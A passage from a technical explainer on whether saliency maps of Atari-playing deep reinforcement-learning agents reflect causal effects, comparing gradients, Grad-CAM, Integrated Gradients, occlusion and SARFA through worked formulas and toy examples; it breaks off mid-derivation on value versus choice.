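# Do saliency maps of deep reinforcement-learning agents show what causes their actions? Gradients, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion tested against causal effects

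## What a saliency map of a game-playing agent claims, and what would make it true

A saliency map assigns each pixel or region of a neural network's input a number for its importance to the network's output. Researchers usually show the map as a coloured overlay on the input, brighter where the number is higher. They first used saliency maps for image classification and later applied them to deep reinforcement-learning agents, in which a neural network chooses a series of actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Most of this work uses Atari 2600 games, which provide a screen, a few discrete joystick moves and a score that can serve as the reward. The best-known agent of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN).

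In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and a ball that gets through a gap in the wall can bounce around above it and clear many bricks quickly. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) includes a trained A2C agent's saliency map, which strongly highlights such a gap. A viewer who knows the game will readily conclude that the agent aims at the gap. Researchers have read maps in much the same way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) saw the far left of the brick wall stay lit on their maps for about 70 frames, and described their agent as having entered a "tunneling mode".

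The viewer's conclusion combines different kinds of claims. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in a fixed pattern: some concept is salient, so the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour. For Breakout, the viewer would say that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. The viewer can read only the first claim off the map, because the other two depend on what the network computes.

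### What goes into a DQN and what comes out

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the DQN, describes how the software turns each screen grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. The software then stacks the four most recent frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the software keeps only one in every three or four frames of the game, so the stacked frames are not consecutive.

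The numbers pass through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through fully connected layers. The main design choice in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) is to end the network with a separate output for each possible action, up to 18 for the full joystick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, the whole network takes about twenty lines of code, and none of them contains a variable for a ball, a paddle or a gap.

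Each output is a Q-value, the network's estimate of the discounted future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays on as usual:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the state (the stack of four frames), a is the action, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from this step onwards, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, except for occasional random moves to explore.

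The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values over the actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each. For an agent that always picks the best action it is simply the highest Q-value. The textbook advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which for such an agent is always zero for the action it picks and so gives nothing to measure. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the plain mean over all n actions instead:

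A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/n) × [Q(s, a₁) + … + Q(s, aₙ)]

They did so to make training more stable. The change shifts every advantage in a state by the same constant, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. "Advantage" has this second meaning from here on.

A Q-value therefore mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. Wang and colleagues give the example of the racing game Enduro, where the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is imminent, but some situations are better than others throughout the game. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) complain in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that people who apply saliency maps to DQNs often ignore this distinction.

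Many saliency studies use A2C (advantage actor-critic) or PPO (proximal policy optimisation) agents. Their networks output a preference for each action, which sets the probability of picking it, and one estimate of the state value. These agents have no Q-values, so their saliency maps concern either the action preferences or the state value, and findings about those maps may not hold for a DQN.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

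A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches what actually drives the agent's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction for language models, and it also applies to game screens. Someone who plays Breakout watches the ball and the paddle, so a map that highlights them looks sensible, while a map that highlights the score counter looks like a mistake. But a network could depend on the score counter, and then the map that highlights it would be the faithful one.

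Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. People's opinions of a map are not evidence either, because if they already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the map. Huber and colleagues raise the same worry about user studies of game-playing agents, which might measure only how convincing the maps look.

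Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which can be tested by erasing the high-scoring parts and seeing whether the decision changes. They point out that such maps assume the parts contribute independently of one another. They also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any simplified account of a network will be wrong for some input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

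### Four effects to check a map against

"What drives the output" can mean at least four things for a game-playing agent.

The pixel effect is the change in a chosen output when given pixels take on stated values and everything else stays as it was. For a DQN and an action a:

pixel effect = Q(s, a) − Q(s with pixels i replaced by v, a)

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, compute this difference with i as all the pixels of one object and v as the background colour. They interpret a positive difference as a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative difference as a "bad" one. This is still a pixel effect, because the method removes only the object's image and leaves the object in the game.

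The object effect is the change in a chosen output when the experimenter moves, alters or removes the object in the game itself and the game redraws the screen. If a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is covering a pellet, painting over the ghost leaves an empty patch of corridor, whereas removing it from the game reveals the pellet. The original Atari games make such changes hard because they hold their state in 128 bytes of unlabelled memory. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) therefore rewrites several games so that an experimenter can export the state at any moment, edit it and resume play. Sometimes careful painting produces exactly the screen the game would have drawn, and then painting and editing the game have the same effect on that one decision.

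The decision effect is whether the intervention changes the action the agent picks. The behavioural effect is the change in score or conduct over a stretch of play. The behavioural effect comes closest to what the viewer of the Breakout map meant, since aiming takes many moves. Foley and colleagues designed a test of this effect for PPO agents. They give the agent a wall with a tunnel complete except for one brick and count the steps until that brick is gone. Repeating the test for every brick in the wall shows whether the agent exploits tunnels in general or merely hits certain places often.

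These effects can disagree with one another even in a simple case. Suppose a DQN has three actions and returns the following Q-values (the numbers are invented):

| Screen | Q(stay) | Q(left) | Q(right) | Advantage of right | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | right |
| Score counter painted over | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 | right |
| Ball painted over | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | −0.1 | stay |

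The score counter has an effect of 3.0 on the Q-value of "right" but no effect on its advantage. The ball has an effect of only 0.4 on the Q-value and 0.3 on the advantage, but it alone changes the decision. A map that highlights the score counter strongly and the ball barely would be faithful to the Q-value but badly misleading about the choice of action. Evaluating the map therefore requires first specifying which output it is supposed to explain.

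### What to put in the hole

The replacement v matters as much as the output. The network takes exactly 28,224 numbers as input, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value with another. Huber and colleagues note that black is a natural choice for Atari because most of the games have a background close to black. Grey is another option, but Greydanus and colleagues object that a patch of constant colour adds edges and shades to the image, and they prefer to blur.

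The measured effect of the gap in the Breakout wall depends on what replaces its pixels, and each replacement correctly measures the effect of a different change. The gap is already black, so replacing its pixels with black changes nothing and the pixel effect is exactly zero, whatever the agent has learned. Replacing them with the colour of the bricks gives the effect of closing the gap, which is presumably what the viewer cares about. Blurring gives a third result, because it leaves the middle of a wide gap unchanged and smears the edges of the bricks around it.

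Researchers also disagree in principle about how to remove a feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that removal has to be an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the feature without regard to what usually goes with it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, hold that the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability is to draw the missing values from their distribution given the rest of the input. If the second rule is used to remove the ball from the newest of the four frames, the most likely replacement is the ball itself, in about the same place, because the three older frames show where it was heading. The measured effect is then near zero even for a network that depends entirely on those pixels. That result is reasonable as a measure of what information the pixels add. For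 finding what causes the agent's output, Janzing and colleagues' approach is better, although it feeds the network some screens that the game would never produce.

### Taking the ball out of one frame

The stack of frames adds a complication that photographs do not have. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) points out that a single screen of Pong, a table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not its speed or direction. A DQN can infer the ball's motion only by comparing frames.

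If the ball is at columns 20, 23, 26 and 29 in the four frames, oldest first, it is moving three columns to the right per frame. Erasing it from the newest frame removes both its current position and the latest evidence of its speed, so the stack shows a ball that moved right and then vanished. Erasing it from the three older frames keeps its current position but removes its motion. Moving the ball in only the newest frame also changes its apparent motion. If it is moved from column 29 to 26, it appears to have stopped, and if it is moved to 23, it appears to have turned round. To change the ball's position without changing its motion, the experimenter has to shift it by the same amount in all four frames.

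The ball therefore has more than one effect, and a test that edits only the latest frame measures the effects of its position and motion together. The assumption of independent contributions also clearly fails here, because the ball's pixels in one frame give the network little information without those in another.

### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change besides the pixels.

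A distortion changes the pixels without changing the state of the game or its meaning. For example, blurring the ball in a frame of Pong leaves the ball at the same spot in the game. Most saliency methods that alter the input work this way. Atrey and colleagues object that the resulting images do not fit the process that generates the game's screens, so the network's function may not be well defined on them. Strictly, the function is defined, because the network returns Q-values for any 28,224 numbers. But training never corrected its outputs on such screens, so those outputs may have little bearing on ordinary play.

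A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under study. For example, mirroring the Breakout wall from left to right moves the gap to the other side of the screen, but it is still a gap. If the agent aims at gaps, it should treat the moved gap in much the same way.

A fat-hand intervention changes other relevant things besides the one it is meant to change, like a hand too thick to press a single key. Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, an experimenter might teleport the player to bring it closer to one enemy. The move would also change the player's distance to every other enemy and which passages are open to it, and any change in the agent's output could come from those differences.

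An intervention's class depends on the concept. Mirroring the wall of bricks preserves "there is a gap" but not "there is a gap on the side where the paddle stands", and an agent might respond only to the second. Atrey and colleagues therefore made another version of the Breakout screen in which they mirrored the ball and paddle along with the bricks.

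## How the four kinds of saliency map are computed

Gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients all use derivatives, so computing them requires access to the network's weights. Occlusion only requires running the network on altered screens and reading its outputs. Applying these methods to a DQN mostly means using the Q-value of an action in place of the score an image classifier outputs for each class.

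### Gradients

The derivative of a Q-value with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the Q-value changes as the pixel gets brighter. A gradient map shows this derivative for every pixel xᵢ:

gradientᵢ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂xᵢ

If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, raising its brightness by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.005. Iyer and colleagues derive the map by approximating the network near the current state with a linear function, Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b, where the weights w are the derivatives. They also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need the least change to affect the Q-value.

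Computing the map takes little compute. The software runs the network forward once, then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to the input, much as it does in training to adjust the weights. This single backward pass yields all 28,224 derivatives. The full table of derivatives, with a row for every output, is called the Jacobian, which is why the term "Jacobian saliency" often appears in papers on game-playing agents. For a DQN with 18 actions, the Jacobian has 18 × 28,224 = 508,032 entries, and a map shows one row of it.

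That row still holds four numbers for every position on the screen, one per frame, so the researcher has to show four maps or merge them. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the sign of each derivative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists both the signed derivative and its absolute value as standard. The absolute value doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the Q-value.

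Wang and colleagues applied gradient maps to Atari agents in 2015. Their dueling network is a variant of the DQN with one branch for the state value and another for the advantages, and they took the absolute derivatives of each branch separately. They displayed each map in the red channel of an image, with the grey game frame in the green and blue channels, so pixels with large derivatives turned red. In Enduro, the state-value map highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little until a car was directly in front.

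A standard DQN has no such branches, but the same separation is possible because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The gradient of the advantage is the gradient of Q(s, a) minus the average gradient over all actions, and computing it still takes only one backward pass. The separation can matter a great deal in a game like Seaquest, where Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, in states with an average value of about 15. A gradient map of the Q-value there shows what changes a number near 15, and the difference that determines the action is a tiny part of that number.

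*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) applied gradient maps to DQNs for three Atari games. Its viewer plots thousands of game states as points, and clicking on a point shows that state's screen and gradient map.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the input, computing the gradient, and averaging the results over N noisy copies:

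SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) × [|∂Q(s + ε₁, a)/∂xᵢ| + … + |∂Q(s + ε_N, a)/∂xᵢ|]

Each ε is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel, with standard deviation σ. The method takes N times as much computation as a plain gradient. A small σ keeps the copies close to the real screen, while a large σ gives a steadier map that describes a wider neighbourhood of screens. Sarpong and Commey point out that without the absolute-value bars, the average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original output averaged over the noise, but with the bars it is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

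### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, and the dimensions of that layer set the resolution of the map. In the standard DQN, as Wang and colleagues list them, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move 4 pixels at a time, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move 2 at a time, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move 1 at a time. A filter of width k that moves in steps of t fits into a row of n values at (n − k)/t + 1 positions:

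- First layer: (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20
- Second layer: (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9
- Third layer: (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7

Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map. The last convolutional layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels, each with 7 × 7 = 49 cells.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the part of the screen that each cell of the third layer depends on. A cell takes input from 3 by 3 cells of the second layer. Those depend on 8 by 8 cells of the first layer (4 + 2 × 2 = 8), which depend on 36 by 36 pixels (8 + 7 × 4 = 36). Each of the 49 cells therefore depends on a patch that covers nearly a fifth of the frame. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart and overlap by 28.

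To explain an action a, the software runs the network forward and stores the activations A of the last convolutional layer. It then computes the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to each of those 3,136 numbers. Averaging the derivatives over the 49 positions gives each channel k a single weight:

αₖ = (1/49) × sum over positions (i, j) of ∂Q(s, a)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

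Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + … + α₆₄A₆₄(i, j))

As an invented example, suppose only two channels are active, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their activations are 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A cell where they are 0.2 and 2 gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which becomes 0. The software usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the frame. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes the rescaling as standard practice.

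Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only if the network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer and feeds the averages straight into a single output layer. A DQN has another fully connected layer in between, so a researcher would have to replace that part of the network and retrain it to use CAM, which would produce a different agent. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) proves that for networks that suit CAM, the averaged gradients equal CAM's weights up to a constant. The averaged gradients also provide weights for networks where CAM can't be used. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as similar to "gradient × input", a common variant of the gradient map that multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Grad-CAM multiplies the values of the cells in the last convolutional layer by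 derivatives that have first been averaged over positions.

The procedure loses several kinds of detail, especially position, because a ball a few pixels across and a paddle 20 pixels away can fall within the same patch. Enlarging the grid can also place highlights near the edge of a map about 12 pixels too far out. For example, the top-left cell is computed from pixels 1 to 36 in each direction, centred on 18.5, but ordinary resizing spreads its value around pixel 6.5.

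A Grad-CAM map does not separate the ball's current position from its earlier ones, because the first layer's filters combine all four frames and the later channels have no separate frames. Grad-CAM also averages each channel's derivatives over all positions, which discards any difference in the channel's effect between one place and another. HiResCAM keeps these differences by multiplying every cell by its own derivative.

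Setting negative values to zero makes sense for a classifier, where the user wants the evidence for a class. For a Q-value, it can remove an enemy from the map because the enemy lowers the expected reward. Rescaling also makes a map of tiny values look as bright as a map of large ones.

A researcher could recover some detail by applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer. In a DQN, the first layer would give a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels, but filters that small can detect only edges and fragments of objects. A short companion paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), justifies using the last convolutional layers because they are expected to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". The paper is about image classifiers and gives no evidence on whether the seven rows of cells in a DQN's last convolutional layer are enough for a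 game of small moving objects.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it partly because the plain gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off. Instead of taking the gradient only at the input x, the method takes it at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to x:

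IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Q(x′ + α(x − x′), a)/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline is black, moving along the line fades the frames in. All four frames are black at α = 0, every pixel has half its brightness at α = 0.5, and the frames are the real ones at α = 1. The integral averages the derivative with respect to the pixel over the fade, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value. A pixel that equals the baseline therefore always gets zero. With a black baseline, that includes every pixel of the gap in the Breakout wall.

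The numbers for all pixels add up to the difference between the two outputs:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = Q(x, a) − Q(x′, a)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Over a short stretch of the line, the change in the Q-value is the sum over pixels of each pixel's derivative times its small change. Adding up all the stretches shows that the pixels' scores sum to the total change in the Q-value.

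Suppose a toy network takes two pixels and outputs Q = 8 × x₁ × x₂. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and a black baseline, Q is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline. At point α on the line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 8 × 0.5α = 4α. This averages 2 over the line, so the first pixel gets 1 × 2 = 2. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 8α, which averages 4, so the second pixel gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The two values add up to 4, the change in Q from the baseline to the input.

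A real network allows no such exact calculation, so the software takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × sum for k = 1 to m of ∂Q(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), a)/∂xᵢ

With m = 20, each pixel of the toy network gets a score of 2.1 instead of 2, so the total of 4.2 is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues report that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation system. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the user should increase m. This check can detect numerical errors but not a poorly chosen baseline.

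Choosing a baseline is harder for a DQN than for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output itself. A black image meets that condition for their image classifiers, but nothing in a DQN's training pushes the Q-values of a black screen towards zero. Huber and colleagues noticed that their DQNs sometimes gave a higher value to a screen with every pixel replaced than to the real screen. If such a screen is the baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to a negative number, even if the agent is in a good position.

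The straight line is also a choice, since any other smooth path from baseline to input would satisfy completeness but divide the total differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal scores to two pixels that have interchangeable roles in the network and equal values in both the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients also preserves sums and differences, so a map of the advantage is the map of Q(s, a) minus the average of the maps for all the actions.

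Atrey and colleagues surveyed the use of saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They searched for four types: maps based on gradients, blurring, object masking, and attention layers, which a standard DQN lacks. These did not include Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

### Occlusion with patches, blurs and objects

Occlusion measures the effect of a change by making the change and running the network again. In its simplest form, a square patch of one colour slides across the screen, and the map records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls at each position. This is the pixel effect from the previous section, with the pixels under the patch as i and the patch's colour as v. Larger patches need fewer forward passes but give a coarser map. An 84 by 84 screen takes 7,056 passes with single-pixel patches and 1,764 with 2 by 2 patches. Huber and colleagues timed these on DQNs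 at about 10.9 and 2.8 seconds per map on a single graphics card.

Greydanus and colleagues introduced the best-known occlusion method for Atari agents because they found gradient maps of such agents generally poor. They blur a small round area and leave the rest of the screen sharp:

altered screen = screen × (1 − M) + blurred screen × M

M is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades out smoothly around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blurred screen is a copy of the whole frame, blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the agent less certain where the ball is. They score each point by the squared change in the outputs for all actions together:

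blur saliency = ½ × sum over actions of (output before − output after)²

They also made a second map from the squared change in the state value. Their agents were trained with A3C, a method closely related to A2C that learns from many games in parallel. The outputs in the formula were the raw action preferences. Using the final probabilities instead gave less sharp maps. To save time, they blurred only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result. This takes 256 forward passes (16 × 16) on their 80 by 80 frames, and would take 289 (17 × 17) on a DQN's frames.

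Applying blur saliency to a DQN requires choosing which of its four input frames to blur. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame for their A3C agents, which received one frame at a time and carried earlier information in a memory. The closest equivalent for a DQN is to blur only the newest frame, but the ball then stays sharp in the other three. A paper that uses blur saliency on a DQN therefore needs to state which frames were blurred.

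Iyer and colleagues paint over whole objects, which they first find by template matching. Their software slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marks the places where the two match closely. They demonstrated the maps in Ms. Pac-Man on a double DQN (a DQN with a modified training rule) that had four convolutional layers with pooling between them instead of the usual three. They report that k objects require 2k forward passes, but k + 1 would be enough because the original screen is the same for every object. The method is fast and its maps are easy to read, but it can highlight only objects for which someone has supplied a template.

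### SARFA and the action that was chosen

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that these scores include changes that don't affect the agent's choice. If covering something lowers every Q-value equally, the choice stays the same, but the squared change and the change in one Q-value are both still nonzero. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), combines two quantities to exclude such changes.

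The first is specific to the chosen action a. SARFA turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures how much the chosen action's share drops when the screen s changes to s′:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b))

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged, so a uniform change gives Δp = 0.

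The second quantity concerns the other actions. SARFA computes their shares without the chosen action, before and after the change, and measures how far apart the two sets of shares are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It converts D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the other actions are reshuffled among themselves. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

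SARFA = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The invented Q-values from the previous section show how much the choice of formula matters. Painting over the score counter lowered all the Q-values equally, and only painting over the ball changed the decision.

| Painted over | Change in Q(right) alone | Half the squared change over all actions | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score counter | 3.0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.18 |

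For the ball, the share of "right" falls from 0.402 to 0.301, so Δp is 0.101. The other two actions barely change relative to each other, so D is about 0.001 and K is 0.999. The harmonic mean of Δp and K is 0.18. The score counter is about 7 times as important as the ball when measured by the change in Q(right), and about 160 times as important when measured by the squared change, but SARFA gives the counter no importance.

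SARFA's second ingredient is more debatable than its first, because it lowers an object's score when removing the object changes the balance among the other actions. If the removal turns a poor alternative into an excellent one, the object bears on why the agent did not take that alternative. The shares also depend on the scale of the Q-values. When the gap between the two best actions is 0.04, as in Seaquest, their shares are almost equal. Multiplying all the rewards in a game by ten would change the map even if the agent played identically.

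SARFA has no fixed method for altering the screen. For Atari, Puri and colleagues used the blur and the trained agents of Greydanus and colleagues. These agents output action preferences instead of Q-values. Huber and colleagues later applied SARFA to DQNs with both blurring and black circles.

### Related methods and running times

The studies discussed in later sections also use three other methods. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the screen and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies that leave it visible. LIME divides the screen into small regions, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the network's output based on which regions remain visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it.

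Huber and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per map for RISE with 3,000 masks, and up to 34 seconds for LIME with one way of dividing the screen. For their main comparison they accepted only settings that took at most about 3 seconds per map. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 900 decisions a minute, and computing a map for each at 3 seconds per map would take 45 minutes. This is one reason researchers who use occlusion settle for coarse grids or a sample of states.

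The table compares the methods on one state of a standard DQN. In the cost column, a "gradient" means one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | What it needs | Cost of one map | Output it explains | What it means by absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Network weights | 1 gradient | Any one output, such as a Q-value or an advantage | Nothing; it considers only tiny changes in brightness |
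| SmoothGrad | Network weights, noise level σ | N gradients | Same as gradient | Nothing; it considers tiny changes around noisy copies |
| Grad-CAM | Network weights, choice of convolutional layer | 1 gradient, back to that layer only | Any one output, positive contributions only | No stated reference; a cell with zero activation scores zero |
| Integrated Gradients | Network weights, baseline | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Difference between an output on the screen and on the baseline | The baseline, often a black screen |
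| Patch occlusion | Outputs only, patch size and colour | 1,765 forward passes for 2 by 2 patches | Q-value of the chosen action | The patch's colour |
| Blur saliency | Outputs only, blur settings | 290 forward passes at every fifth pixel | All action outputs together, without sign | A local blur |
| Object saliency | Outputs only, a template for each object | k + 1 forward passes for k objects | Q-value of the chosen action, with sign | The background colour |
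| SARFA | Outputs for all actions, a way to alter the screen | Same as the occlusion method it uses | Share of the chosen action relative to the others | Whatever the user puts in; a blur in the original Atari examples |

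## Why the maps can differ from causal effects: the mathematics

Occlusion measures a pixel effect directly, so its numbers are exact for the patch and colour it uses. The other methods match them only for certain kinds of network. The simplest is a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

Replacing pixel i with the value v lowers Q by wᵢ × (xᵢ − v). Integrated Gradients gives this same number if v is the pixel's value in the baseline, because the derivative is wᵢ everywhere on the line between the baseline and the input. A gradient map gives only wᵢ, the effect per unit of brightness. Suppose Q = 2x₁ + 6x₂, with a bright first pixel (1) and a dim second one (0.1). Painting each pixel black lowers Q by 2 and 0.6 respectively, but the gradients are 2 and 6, so the gradient map wrongly ranks the second pixel above the first. Multiplying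 each derivative by the pixel's change in brightness gives the correct effects.

Integrated Gradients is also exact for any network that adds up a separate function of each pixel, even if those functions are nonlinear. Grad-CAM is exact for the effects of cells in the last convolutional layer, rather than pixels, when the network averages each channel of that layer and feeds the averages into a single output layer. Before clipping and rescaling, each cell's value in the map is then the drop in output from setting that cell to zero in every channel.

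A DQN belongs to none of these classes. It consists of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out that any network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of a change that stays within one region. Painting over an object can cross many regions, and then the methods' results start to differ.

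### Redundancy and saturation

Suppose Q = 10 × min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, and both pixels are fully bright (x₁ = x₂ = 1). Either pixel alone is enough to keep Q at 10. Both gradients are 0, because making one pixel slightly darker doesn't change Q. Painting one pixel black doesn't change Q either, so occluding each pixel separately also gives 0. Painting both black lowers Q by 10. Gradients and single-pixel occlusion therefore both produce a blank map for an agent that depends entirely on these two pixels.

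Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns 5 to each pixel. Along the line from black, the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 at the halfway point, so each derivative is 10 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 5. The total of 10 equals the effect of removing both pixels, but 5 is not the effect of removing either pixel alone.

The opposite kind of network can produce the same scores. If Q = 10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the agent needs both pixels, and removing either one lowers Q from 10 to 0. Integrated Gradients again gives 5 and 5, because the derivatives are now 0 for the first half of the line and 10 for the second.

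| Network and input | Gradients | Single occlusions | Integrated Gradients | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The last row is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. They compare Integrated Gradients, which gives all the credit to the smaller input, with a method that splits it equally, and call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". That is fair for the question of how to share credit, but setting x₂ to zero has a definite effect. The output falls from 1 to 0, although Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of 0.

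A zero on a gradient map is especially weak evidence that a pixel does not matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the derivative is zero at this input, and it is the only one a gradient map can establish. A stronger claim is that the output does not depend on the pixel anywhere near this input, and the strongest is that the output does not depend on the pixel at any input. In the first network of the table, the first two claims are true of both pixels and the third is false.

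In a flat region, SmoothGrad gives a nonzero result only if its noise is large enough to move some samples out of the region. In the first network, the sum x₁ + x₂ would have to fall from 2 to below 1. With noise of σ = 0.1 per pixel, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The fall would have to be about seven standard deviations, so SmoothGrad also returns practically zero.

The more direct remedy is to occlude groups of pixels together. Testing every group is impossible, and even testing every pair would take nearly 11 hours per map, because an 84 by 84 screen has about 24.9 million pairs of positions. That estimate uses the speed Huber and colleagues measured for single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to score groups anyway. It proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail, even for very simple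 functions, and that group scores can succeed in such cases.

On a game screen, the natural groups of pixels are objects. Covering the whole ball deals with redundancy among its pixels, but not with redundancy between objects. If the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball closely, a network could get the ball's height from either one. Covering each separately might then show little effect, and an experimenter would think to cover both only if they suspected the connection.

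### Value against choice

The mismatch between Q-values and choices arises even in a linear network, where occlusion and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly. Let s be a pixel of the score counter and b a pixel of the ball, both equal to 1, and let an agent have two actions:

Q(left) = 5s + 2b

Q(right) = 5s + 1

The advantage of "left" simplifies to b − 0.5, so the score drops out.

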